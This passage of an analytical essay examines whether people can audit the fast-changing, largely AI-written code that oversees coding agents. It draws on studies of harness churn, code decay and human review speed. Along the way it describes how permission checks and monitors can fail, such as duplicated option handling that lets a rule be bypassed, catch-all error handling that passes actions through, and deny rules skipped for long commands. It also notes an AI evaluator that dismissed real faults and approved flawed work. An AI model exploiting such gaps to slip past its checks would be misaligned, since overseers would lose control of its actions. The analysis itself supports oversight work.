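| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 | 13 | 3 hours |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7 | 3 hours |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 | 14 | 4 hours |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 | 14 | 18 hours |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 4 hours |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 | 421 | 43 minutes |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 | 52 | 39 hours |

The paper calls the harnesses' pace "hyper-churn" and says it far exceeds that of traditional open-source projects, which is true of releases but not of commits or reviews. VS Code had more commits per day than any of the harnesses and the shortest review time of all. The word "churn" also suggests that the paper compared lines changed, when it compared releases, commits and bug reports.

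The release counts also need care. Qwen Code, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 288 releases in 201 days, or about ten a week. Ben Sghaier and colleagues left out previews and nightly builds when they chose versions for their experiment, which left only about 44 releases, or roughly 1.5 a week. That is still about twice VS Code's rate. The totals for other harnesses may include such builds too. OpenHands CLI has a low count partly because it is a thin layer over a kit that its developers maintain elsewhere.

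If an audit took a month, Codex's programmers would make about 390 commits and publish more than 50 releases during it at these rates. VS Code's would make over 1,400 commits and publish three or four releases. The VS Code auditor would have more changes to catch up on. By the time the Codex audit was finished, most people would have replaced the audited version, because these tools typically update themselves or press users to update them. A company that wanted people to run only audited versions would have to hold back updates, including urgent security fixes.

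The harnesses also receive bug reports quickly. OpenCode received 8,621 in 278 days and closed 54% of them, while VS Code closed 89% of a much larger number. About 30% of the harnesses' commits fixed bugs. An auditor's findings would join the backlog of bug reports, and the owner might not address them soon unless the auditor could block a release.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

When an agent's performance changes after an update, users usually attribute the change to the model. To isolate the harness's effect, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for 3,500 attempts in all. A task counted as solved only if the agent's fix passed all the project's tests.

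The agent solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with individual releases ranging from 23% to 39%. One of the earliest releases had the highest score. The correlation between release order and score was 0.21, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 23% of the time. With only 50 tasks, solving one more in both runs raises the score by two points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

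Token use did rise by over 70%, from an average of 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. The rise was uneven, with a low of about 217,000 in between, but the upward trend was strong (a correlation of 0.74).

A comparison of the first and last five releases showed that the text sent to the model at the start had grown by 8% and the number of exchanges by 18%. These increases compound because the harness resends the whole conversation at each exchange. If token use rises with the square of the number of exchanges, together they would explain an increase in token use of about 50%. Something else, perhaps longer tool output, presumably accounts for the rest.

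For example, version 0.1.5 rewrote the tools that search a project's files and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. The agent still solved 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens. All the project's automated tests passed, because they check whether the code works, not how the agent behaves. The paper elsewhere gives the increase for this release as 139%, and its figures for another release are also inconsistent, so the trend across all 35 releases is more reliable than any single comparison.

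The same thing could happen to a monitor that uses an AI model. If a programmer reformats the commands the monitor reads, or shortens long ones, the monitor's verdicts may change even if every test still passes. A harness change can therefore make earlier experiments on the monitor out of date, just as a new model can.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that more code does not mean better agents, which seems right for fixing bugs with this model. But the score counts only solved tasks, so a translated interface or a better permission check could not have raised it. The researchers also found that releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks, though these releases used more tokens. The experiment covers one harness and one fairly modest model, and a stronger model might cope differently with longer prompts.

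They also report that releases in which a larger share of the changes to security code were fixes tended to use fewer tokens and tool calls, which is encouraging for oversight code. I would not rely on this, because they looked for links between ten parts of the harness, nine measures of change and three outcomes, and found only six when comparing each release with the one before. With up to 270 combinations, about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

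### What developers have removed

In the experiment, token use tended to fall when a release removed more lines of code than the previous release had. The correlation was modest (−0.35), and it disappeared (−0.08) when Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared the releases directly instead of looking at the change from one to the next.

It may also be a coincidence. They tested 22 characteristics of releases against three outcomes, and about three of those 66 tests would look significant by chance. They say they corrected for this, but the p-value they report for deletions, 0.042, is what a correlation of that size gives without correction.

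The paper's example is version 0.5.0, which removed five unused modules totaling 817 lines. In one passage, token use falls from 517,000 to 450,000 per task. In another, the same release uses 561,000 tokens per task, which would be an increase, and is cited as an example of declining quality because the agent solved fewer tasks than before. Deleting unused code is still worthwhile for an auditor, who has 817 fewer lines to read.

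Anthropic describes a more deliberate effort to simplify a harness in an engineering post about building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it approached what it treated as its text limit, so from time to time the harness replaced the agent with a fresh one that received notes from the last. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer removed the restarts. The harness also divided the work into short stages of one feature each, which became unnecessary with Opus 4.6.

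The engineer first tried to cut the harness back drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better, and the engineer kept a planner and an evaluator. Without the planner, the agent built less ambitious applications. The evaluator is a second AI agent that tries out the finished application and reports faults. With the newer model, the evaluator ran once at the end instead of after every stage, and on easier tasks it was no longer worth its cost.

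The evaluator is the part most like a monitor, although it checks quality rather than safety. At first it would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the work. The engineer corrected this over several rounds by reading its logs and rewriting its prompt. The post gives no line counts, but this kind of work adds text that someone would have to check, even when the code gets shorter.

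This method of removal is much harder to use on oversight software. If an application comes out just as well without the staged work, the stages weren't needed. But a month without incidents after a company removes a permission check doesn't show that the check was useless, because the agent may not have tried anything dangerous that month. The company would have to test the check with deliberate attacks before safely deleting it.

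Barbaste and colleagues found similar removals elsewhere. OpenHands cut its methods for shortening long conversations from ten to three, since most of the specialised ones had proved unnecessary. Gemini CLI dropped its special tool for saving memories but added a background agent that proposes things to remember. Mistral Vibe's developers replaced an editing tool built around search-and-replace blocks with one that requires an exact match, a change Barbaste and colleagues attribute to stronger models. Mistral Vibe still grew by 77% in the same quarter.

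## What happens to code that AI writes and keeps extending

The companies behind the best-known harnesses now have AI write most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from a few per cent before it released Claude Code in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that spring that AI was writing "roughly 80%" of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

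These figures count different things. Anthropic counts merged code that Claude authored. Google counts new code, and its April figure was still current in October, when EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) appeared. Brockman gave a spoken estimate and added that it was hard to know how much code AI was not writing. OpenAI has published the more precise figure that Codex generates 99.8% of the company's weekly output tokens, but those tokens include work by its lawyers and recruiters.

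The shares also describe recent code, not all the code in use. A company could truthfully report 80% even if people wrote most of the program the new code was added to.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote a fifth of that code, they were writing 1.6 times as much as before, and if they wrote a tenth, 0.8 times as much. So most of Claude's code seems to be in addition to what people would have written anyway. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of lines is what matters to an auditor.

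The companies are vaguer about human review. Pichai said that all the code was "approved by engineers" (quoted by Keegan in Sherwood News), but approval can mean reading the code closely or just clicking a button. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work. It also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. The company expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

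### Traces of AI in public code

Outside researchers can't inspect these companies' private code, but they can look for AI in public projects. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories, which store the code and history of software projects. They looked for four kinds of trace left by coding agents: an account belonging to the agent, a signature in a commit message, a tag added to a programmer's name, and a configuration file for the agent.

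Each kind of trace that coding agents leave misses most of their activity. A search for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits up to October 2025. Adding the signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. The true number is higher, because some agents work under the programmer's name and leave no mark.

Khosravani and Mockus put the agents' combined output at over 320,000 commits a month, up from 75,000 in December 2024. They date the higher figure to the April 2026 data in their abstract, but to mid-2025 in a chart caption. The earlier date seems more likely because the April 2026 data probably miss much of the newer work. Claude Code's total in those data is only 4% above the October total and covers exactly the same number of projects.

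More recent data come from pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. Amplifying, a website that tracks AI agents, estimates that programmers opened 293,000 pull requests marked as Codex's in one week of November 2026. Projects had merged about 86% of such requests over the previous two months, but only 3.5% of the merged ones had a review record on GitHub. Some people will have read the changes without leaving a record, especially in one-person projects.

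### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what a program is like after an agent has changed it many times, which commit counts can't show. It used 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At every checkpoint after the first, the agent has to add features to the program it has already written.

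In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The agent must then extend the tool to support JavaScript and C++, then to search by code structure instead of text, then to fix what it finds, and finally to support Go, Rust and Java. If the agent has tied its first version closely to Python, it has to rework a lot of code when it adds languages at the second and fifth checkpoints.

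The agent starts each checkpoint with its old code and the new requirements, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do when someone runs it, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests. According to the standard prompt, the agent only has to satisfy the specification completely.

That prompt makes the benchmark a test of the condition in Lehman's complexity law, because nobody asks the agent for any clean-up.

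#### How the benchmark measures decline

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions, and verbosity is the share of its lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10
            ÷ mass of all functions

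verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both
            ÷ all lines
```

The square root reduces the influence of length, so that a long but simple function doesn't dominate. Consider a small permission checker with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_request` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| `decide` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| `write_log` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

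Only `decide` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 90, or 0.80. If `decide` had a complexity of 10 and the same length, erosion would be zero, and adding one more decision would raise it to 66 ÷ 84, or 0.79. These jumps mostly average out in a large program, but they can make the score misleading in one this small.

A programmer could also reduce erosion to zero by splitting `decide` into two moderately complex functions. That would probably make the code easier to read, but an auditor would still have to check the same eleven decisions. Like the averages in the studies of older programs, erosion can fall while the amount of code to audit rises.

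Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that any of 137 automatic rules flags as wasteful or that a search finds to be copies. Suppose the rules flag 50 lines of a 200-line program and the search finds 40. If 10 lines are on both lists, 80 different lines count and the verbosity is 0.40. Orlanski and colleagues based the rules partly on wasteful patterns they had seen in agents' code, so the rules may miss bad habits that are more typical of people. That would make agents look worse by comparison.

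### What happened over 196 checkpoints

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

The worst functions grew because the agents kept adding cases to them. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function went from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92, so its mass increased about eighteenfold. The first version used a standard Python library to read the options a user types, but the last used its own code, which handled each of seven options twice, once for the form `--role admin` and once for `--role=admin`.

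Duplication like this is dangerous in a permission check. If a later change tightened the rule for one form and missed the other, a user could get around the rule by typing an equals sign. An auditor would have to compare all seven pairs to rule this out.

Copying also accounts for nearly all of the increase in verbosity. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of lines flagged by the rules grew by 0.3%. So the agents' individual lines stayed about as wasteful as before, but their programs became less organised.

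The programs also became less reliable. The best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 29 of the 196 checkpoints, and no agent completed a whole problem without a failure. This standard is strict because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. Counting only the core tests, the share of checkpoints that agents passed also fell, from 65% to 36%, though the later requirements may have been harder.

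Erosion barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.02). Program length was a better predictor of passing (−0.21) and also correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.50). Of the measures Orlanski and colleagues compared, line count best predicted both. This supports keeping oversight code short, even if its structure is good.

#### Comparison with code that people maintain

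For a human baseline, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 public Python repositories, which ranged from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose in | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
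| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose as the code in the human repositories. Verbosity rose in almost as large a share of the human repositories, though, so the trend isn't unique to AI, and the main difference is how fast it happens.

The speeds are hard to compare because each agent step adds a substantial new feature, while the step between two sampled commits could be a typo fix or a year of work. The human repositories also had continuing maintenance, while the agents' programs were a few checkpoints old and had no maintainer. The gap in the averages is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it.

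A high verbosity score can also reflect a deliberate choice. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library of AI models, is one of the most verbose human repositories, with a score of 0.45. Its maintainers keep a separate copy of similar code for each family of models so that people can understand one model by reading only its files, but a mistake in the copied code may need fixing in many places.

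#### Whether newer models do better

All the models in this experiment are now out of date. The newest were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Successive models from the same company moved in different directions:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
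| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models improved a lot on both measures, while Anthropic's got slightly worse. A company can evidently train a model to write cleaner code, but a more capable model doesn't automatically do so. The choice of harness hardly mattered. When Orlanski and colleagues ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in three harnesses, erosion stayed between 0.71 and 0.72.

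Late-2026 models may well score much better than any of these. The Opus results are a reason to measure this for each new model instead of assuming it.

### What better instructions change

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for good code. One, called anti-slop, listed habits to avoid, such as enormous functions, long chains of conditions and needless wrappers. The other, plan-first, told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

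The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the effect. Its abstract reports that the prompts cut initial verbosity and erosion by "up to a third". A summary later in the paper puts the largest reductions at 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The averages for whole runs allow a check:

| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 34% |
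| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 45% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 57% |

By the same calculation, verbosity fell by 27% to 34%, so "up to a third" is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion. The 62.3% figure may refer only to the first checkpoint.

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's erosion was well below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity of 0.21 was close to the human 0.19. That weakens the claim that AI code is inherently worse than human code. But the prompt told the agent to avoid the large functions that the erosion score counts, so some of the improvement may have come from splitting them into smaller functions that are just as hard to check as a whole.

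Even with the prompts, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. At that average rate, GPT 5.5's advantage of 0.28 in erosion would be gone after about twenty more checkpoints. No problem in the benchmark had more than eight checkpoints, so the rate might change over a longer run.

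The two prompts that made the code cleaner also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% on average. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, compared with 29 without it. For a permission check, an owner might accept slower work and more failed attempts to get code that people can read. The owner would still have to discard the failed attempts rather than merge them, because the check also has to be correct.

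### Two studies of earlier tools

Field studies can show what happens when people direct the AI and decide which code to keep. The most careful ones cover tools that programmers have since largely replaced, so their results are more useful as history than as estimates for current agents.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied the June 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as a programmer typed. The preview officially supported five programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned repositories in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, for a year before and a year after the launch.

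Xu and colleagues measured rework by counting the commits that programmers added to a pull request after submitting it. Rework rose by 2.4% in the languages Copilot supported. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own, while less active contributors produced more. They couldn't see who had used Copilot, and extra rework can also mean that reviewers became stricter. But the shift of work towards experienced reviewers matters for oversight software, because they would be its natural auditors.

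More recent evidence supports this. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in records from 718 firms that reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted AI agents.

#### Cursor and the size of programs

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They used Cursor's configuration files to identify 806 public projects that had adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 projects that had not but were similar in language, age and recent activity.

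He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose complexity rose by 50% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 6% in the matched ones. The 6% is taken as the increase that would have happened anyway, so the increase attributed to Cursor is about 41.5% (1.50 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.415). This works only if the two groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor, and He and colleagues checked that the groups had developed in parallel in the months before adoption.

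The actual estimates were close to that example. Complexity rose by 41.6% and warnings from an automatic code checker by 30.3%, and both increases lasted. The gain in speed did not. Programmers added several times as many lines in the first month, but the effect had disappeared after two months. (The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match its own results.)

Most of the extra complexity came with extra code. After allowing for how fast each project grew, He and colleagues found that Cursor added only about 9% to complexity and had no clear effect on warnings. The 9% is a better guide than the unadjusted 41.6% to whether AI writes worse code, though the larger figure better reflects how much harder an audit becomes.

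The loss of speed is harder to explain. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, which it didn't. They suspect that many programmers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The effects on complexity and warnings were stronger in projects where Cursor's users made at least 80% of the commits, which suggests that Cursor caused them.

Programmers on the comparison projects could also have been using AI, such as Copilot or ChatGPT. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025. The median project had only three contributors, and a company with mandatory reviews and a security team might have caught more of the problems.

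### Whether anyone fixes the faults

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual faults instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public repositories, each marked as the work of one of five AI assistants, and ran automatic checkers on the code immediately before and after each commit. If a new fault appeared on a line the commit had changed, they attributed it to that commit. They then checked whether the fault was still in the latest version of the project.

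About 9% of the commits introduced at least one fault, for a total of 484,366 faults. Of those that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the code. The share was 21.3% for faults less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, so survival didn't fall steadily with age. A plausible reading is that programmers remove most faults early, or delete the code that contains them, and the rest tend to stay.

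The balance between adding and removing faults depended on their type:

| Type of fault | Introduced by AI commits | Compared with faults AI commits fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells, which make code harder to maintain | 432,748 | Slightly fewer introduced than fixed |
| Correctness faults | 28,931 | More introduced than fixed |
| Security faults | 22,687 | About 1.5 times as many introduced as fixed |

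The AI assistants were therefore good at tidying code but added more of the faults that matter most in oversight software. The correctness faults were concentrated in 1,650 commits, and most were references to something undefined. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin added a reference to a variable that didn't exist. The code would crash whenever that part ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

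Some code smells would be serious in a monitor. The most common single problem, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every possible error the same way. Claude added code like this to ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, where it ignored any failure to load a file and kept running. The maintainers fixed it within hours. If the same few lines surrounded a permission check, a crash in the check could let the agent's action through without a warning. Codex treats a failed review as a refusal, but one careless edit could reverse that.

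Liu and colleagues didn't compare their results with human commits, because they couldn't reliably identify code that people had written without AI. So the 22.7% might be better or worse than usual. Two of the researchers also checked by hand a sample of 99 faults the automatic checkers had reported, and 86% were real. The checkers can't detect a badly organised program, which was the main problem in SlopCodeBench.

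### Where the experiment and the field data agree

The experiment and the field studies agree most closely that the code's structure got worse while small faults became hardly more common. In SlopCodeBench the density of flagged lines barely changed, and in public repositories AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. But complexity rose in both the benchmark and the projects that adopted Cursor.

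Duplication nearly doubled in the experiment, but He and colleagues found no statistically significant increase among Cursor's users. The two studies define a duplicate differently, and the checker He and colleagues used usually ignores copies shorter than ten statements. People may also have noticed the copying and removed it, which nobody did in the experiment.

The sizes of the effects can't be compared. The 41.6% is an increase in a project's total complexity, on a measure that gives extra weight to nested decisions, while erosion is the share of complexity in the worst functions. A project's total could rise by 41.6% without any change in its erosion.

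The conditions also differ. The benchmark's agents had no reviewer and no access to the tests, and they had to build on their own early decisions. Cursor's users mostly worked on programs that people had started, and they used older models. A harness at an AI company is somewhere in between, because current agents write most of the new code but engineers approve it and set the standards. None of these studies covered oversight software specifically.

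### Whether AI makes clean-up cheap

AI can also remove, reorganise or replace code. Lehman expected managers to put off this work. If an agent can do it overnight for a few dollars, they have much less reason to delay it, and complexity need not keep rising.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Google completed a complicated code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Many Anthropic employees considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 but believe it was roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree.

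These examples come from companies that sell coding agents, and they concern errors fixed and code moved, not programs that got shorter. SlopCodeBench tested refactoring more directly, with a plan-first prompt that told agents to refactor at every checkpoint. Average erosion fell more for newer models, by 14% for GPT 5.3 Codex, 24% for GPT 5.4 and 41% for GPT 5.5. However, all three models fully passed fewer checkpoints with the prompt than without it.

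Owners can also enforce a structure automatically instead of asking the agent to follow it. *OpenAI details Codex’s improved coding efficiency with new testing harness* (2026), a secondhand account in The Bitcoin Street Journal, reports that OpenAI used automatic checks to reject changes that broke the structural rules of a program of about a million lines, which three engineers built with Codex in five months. A similar check could reject any change that takes a permission checker over 3,000 lines or any function over a complexity of 10. At the limit, the agent would have to simplify existing code before adding more. The owner would still need to prevent the agent from meeting the limit by moving code into another file.

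Easy rewriting has so far produced large programs too. Claude wrote a complete C compiler for Anthropic that can compile the Linux kernel. Liu and colleagues count nearly 500,000 lines added in a few weeks. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude could build a compiler, not to keep it short. An owner who wants a small program has to include a size goal in the task.

Even a successful clean-up makes an earlier audit out of date. If an agent reorganises an audited program of 10,000 lines in one night and cuts it to 7,000, a team that can audit 5,000 lines a month needs about six weeks to approve the new version. If the agent reorganises it again after a month, the team has to start over before it has finished. Refactoring is therefore most useful before an audit. Afterwards, the owner has to limit how often agents may change the code, even when every change would improve it.

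## How much code people and AI reviewers can check

The examples so far have assumed that a team can audit 5,000 lines a month. Since the 1970s, researchers have been measuring how fast people can read code and still find its faults. In 2026, several groups measured how many faults AI reviewers find.

### Reading speed and defects found

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (IBM's journal, 1976) gives the classic figures. Four people inspect the code: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each first studies it alone, at about 125 lines an hour for systems software such as parts of an operating system. They then meet, and one explains the code aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch at least once. Most teams found fewer errors after two hours, so Fagan advised at most two two-hour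 sessions a day.

At these speeds, each person needs nearly 15 hours to inspect 1,000 lines. The group needs 59 person-hours in total, or about one hour for every 17 lines. Inspections of business software went four to six times faster. At the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections of one business program found 82% of all errors found by the end of its first six months in use. That total excludes errors nobody noticed, so the true share may have been lower.

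Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Code reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, so a careful reader at that speed can still miss nearly half. Reading speed mattered even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability. Someone reading another person's code might do better or worse.

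The largest of the older data sets is from Cisco, where 50 developers did 2,500 reviews in ten months. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco its review software, analyzed the data. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. According to a blog post by Conley, the study also found that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

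The Cisco figures count only the defects that reviewers reported, and nobody knows how many they missed. Large changes may also contain a higher share of simple code, which has fewer defects per line to find. The average review covered 1,280 lines, over three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large reviews could have raised the average.

Security audits are slower. *Bugdar* (2025), a paper about an AI security reviewer, mentions two engineers who took ten days to audit 10,000 lines of smart-contract code, which controls money on a blockchain. With eight-hour days, that is about 62 lines per person-hour, and they still missed some vulnerabilities. (The paper's own figure of 0.11 lines a second works out at about 400 lines an hour, which doesn't fit ten days of work.)

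### A condition for keeping up

If a company wants people to read every line that changes, it has to satisfy this condition:

```
changed lines per quarter ≤ reviewers × reading hours each × lines per hour
```

At Fagan's limit of four hours a day, one reviewer can read for 248 hours in a quarter of 62 working days, which is enough for 49,600 lines at 200 lines an hour. Codex's net growth of about 499,000 lines in one quarter would take about 2,500 hours to read, or ten reviewers who did little else that quarter. One person could read a 5,000-line program in 25 hours.

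The answer depends heavily on how carefully people read:

| Kind of reading | Lines per person-hour | 5,000-line program | Codex's growth in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range AgileConnection recommends | 400 | 12.5 hours | 5 reviewers |
| The rate Kemerer and Paulk found effective | 200 | 25 hours | 10 reviewers |
| The security audit in *Bugdar* | 62 | 80 hours | 32 reviewers |
| Fagan's four-person inspection of systems code | 17 | 290 hours | 118 reviewers |

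Few programmers spend 248 hours a quarter on review. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey of 100 people, the median was about three hours a week. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 3.2 hours a week at Google and a self-reported 6.4 among open-source developers. At three hours a week, a reviewer has 39 hours a quarter. Checking Codex's growth would take 64 such reviewers, while the 5,000-line program would still need only one.

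Net growth understates how much code reviewers have to check. If programmers added 700,000 lines to Codex and deleted 201,000, it would grow by 499,000 lines, but reviewers would have 901,000 changed lines to check. That would take about 18 people at 200 lines an hour. Reviewers can't ignore the deletions, since deleting a permission check can be as dangerous as writing a bad one.

Most of Codex, however, is not oversight software. If its sandbox has 10,000 lines, one person could read it in 50 hours, or in 160 hours at the security auditors' speed. Someone would also have to show that the rest of the harness can't interfere with the sandbox, which would take additional time.

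Auditing a program also requires reading all of it, not just every change. One complete reading of Codex's 1.12 million lines would occupy 23 reviewers for a quarter, and later changes can make another one necessary. Fagan's rule was that if programmers rework more than 5% of the material after an inspection, the team should inspect all of it again. For a 5,000-line program, the threshold is 250 lines. One reviewer with 248 hours a quarter could reread that whole program nine times at 200 lines an hour, but only three times at the auditors' speed. A small program can therefore change fairly often and still get a complete reading each time.

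A company that satisfies the condition knows that somebody has read every changed line, but not how many defects they found. At the rate in Kemerer and Paulk's study, nearly half of the defects could remain.

### People checking an AI's work

The older studies measured people reading code that they or their colleagues had written. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in others, and in others had a defect that the checks didn't catch.

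Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were highly confident anyway. Some ran only general checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and some had the evidence and misread it. This is worrying for oversight software because its faults are often silent. For example, when Claude Code skipped its deny rules for very long commands, the commands still worked.

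The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less after the AI had done well, or when they were in a hurry. One rarely looked through a coding agent's work unless it was failing. People who review changes to a monitor could easily start checking less too, once it has worked correctly for months.

Labelling code as AI-written may not make people read it more thoroughly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex passages. But their eyes jumped about the same distance from point to point, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no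 more thoroughly.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra looking helped. The files averaged 77 lines and the time limit was ten minutes, so anyone who finished a file of average length read at least 460 lines an hour. Fourteen participants used the prompt that came with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check against or as background. This suggests that giving reviewers the instructions the agent was following would be a simple improvement.

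Neither experiment tested whether people find AI-written faults as well as human-written ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) comes closer, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more faults, that it was harder to understand, or that the agents responded badly to comments.

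### Review queues and unreviewed changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these imply about three times as many lines per developer (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). To keep up, Meta would have needed about three times as much reviewing time, or reviewers who read three times as fast. Instead, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

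Meta responded by letting software approve some changes without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, checks where a change came from, estimates its risk with a trained model, has an AI reviewer read it, and runs automated tests. The AI reviewer can accept a change only if it classifies every part of the change as a safe type, such as removing dead code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes.

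Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether its review is as good as a person's. RADAR could still give people more time to read oversight software, as long as the company bars changes to that software from automatic approval.

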